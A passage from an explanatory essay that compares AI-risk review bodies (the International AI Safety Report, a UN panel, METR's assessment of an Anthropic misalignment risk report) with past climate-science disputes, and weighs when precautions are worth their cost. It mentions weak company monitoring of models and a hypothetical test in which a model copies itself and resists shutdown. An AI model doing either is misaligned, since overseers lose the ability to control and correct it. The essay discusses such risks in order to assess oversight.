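Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It has appeared in full twice, in 2025 and 2026. The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. METR, by contrast, published an assessment in October 2026 of a risk report by a single company, Anthropic, which makes Claude.

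| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | Can it rule on a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair, and about 30 countries and several international organizations nominate advisers | Mainly published research | No. It describes where experts differ and does not recommend policies |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | Mainly existing research | No. It summarizes evidence without prescribing policy |
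| METR's review of Anthropic | No public authority. METR depends on the company for access | The risk report, with some material withheld from the public | It can publish its own verdict but cannot enforce it |

The first two have broader international backing than the National Research Council's climate panels had. But much of the important evidence about advanced AI is inside companies, and a panel that reads published research can only assess what the companies choose to release. This part was easier for climate reviewers, because rival teams had access to the raw satellite readings.

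Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It found Anthropic's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR also saw unpublished examples, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

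North's committee had reached a similar verdict on the hockey stick, accepting the main conclusion as plausible but rejecting part of the method. METR's review also shares a weakness with the early checks on the satellite record, because METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Readers also cannot examine the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's account of them.

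Much already depends on METR, which ran the trials of programmers, maintains the measure of task length that the expert panel forecasts, and was the first group named in the 2023 question about dangerous abilities. Satellite temperatures similarly depended on a single team for most of the 1990s. METR publishes much of its work, but a second group with the same access to Anthropic's evidence would be a better safeguard than publication alone.

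### Whether any of this could settle the question

The tournament and the 2023 collaboration support the view that no mechanism exists for settling disputes about AI risk. Intelligent people had time, money and a good understanding of their opponents, and still hardly changed their views. None of the reviewing bodies can decide who is right, but no panel decided the satellite dispute either. The lack of a court for AI risk is therefore less serious than the lack of a fact, like the satellites' height, that both sides accept and that would show whose estimate is wrong.

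Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to supplying such a fact. The sceptics in the 2023 study said they would change their minds in response to real demonstrations, but not long theoretical arguments. Their answer, the monthly panel and the first reviews that use unpublished evidence all support the more hopeful view that a mechanism is forming. But tests are better at showing danger than safety. If a model copied itself and resisted shutdown in a test, that would be strong evidence of danger. A model that did neither might be safe, or might not yet be capable enough. METR concluded roughly that Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough.

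Others may object, largely correctly, that the comparison is unfair because it demands something no forecast can supply. Climate scientists settled what the temperature had been, but they haven't settled what warming will do by 2100, and they still disagree about climate sensitivity. That makes climate sensitivity a better comparison for AI risk than the satellite trend. But climate projections rest on physics that scientists can test against past temperatures. No theory that connects an AI system's abilities to the chance of catastrophe has passed a similar test, so forecasters rely on analogies. In the 2023 study, the concerned group thought of intelligent species that had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes.

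Finally, a government that waits for the experts to agree has also made a choice, since it goes without precautions in the meantime. If a precaution would prevent a catastrophe for certain, it is worth its cost whenever

probability of catastrophe × loss > cost of the precaution

For a precaution to be worthwhile, the loss has to be more than 5 times the cost if the risk is 20 per cent, and more than about 830 times if it is 0.12 per cent. Extinction would be so great a loss that even a sceptic could support cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report what their models can do. This may be why the two camps in the joint statement could agree on openness. The gap between their estimates matters much more for expensive measures, such as halting development for years.

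The formula is easy to misuse because, with a large enough loss, it can justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined danger. Real precautions only reduce a risk, and some cause irreversible harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure sooner. Waiting is still reasonable if good evidence will arrive before the harm does. But participants in the 2023 study expected one of their best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap by 2030, so governments will probably have to decide while the experts still disagree.
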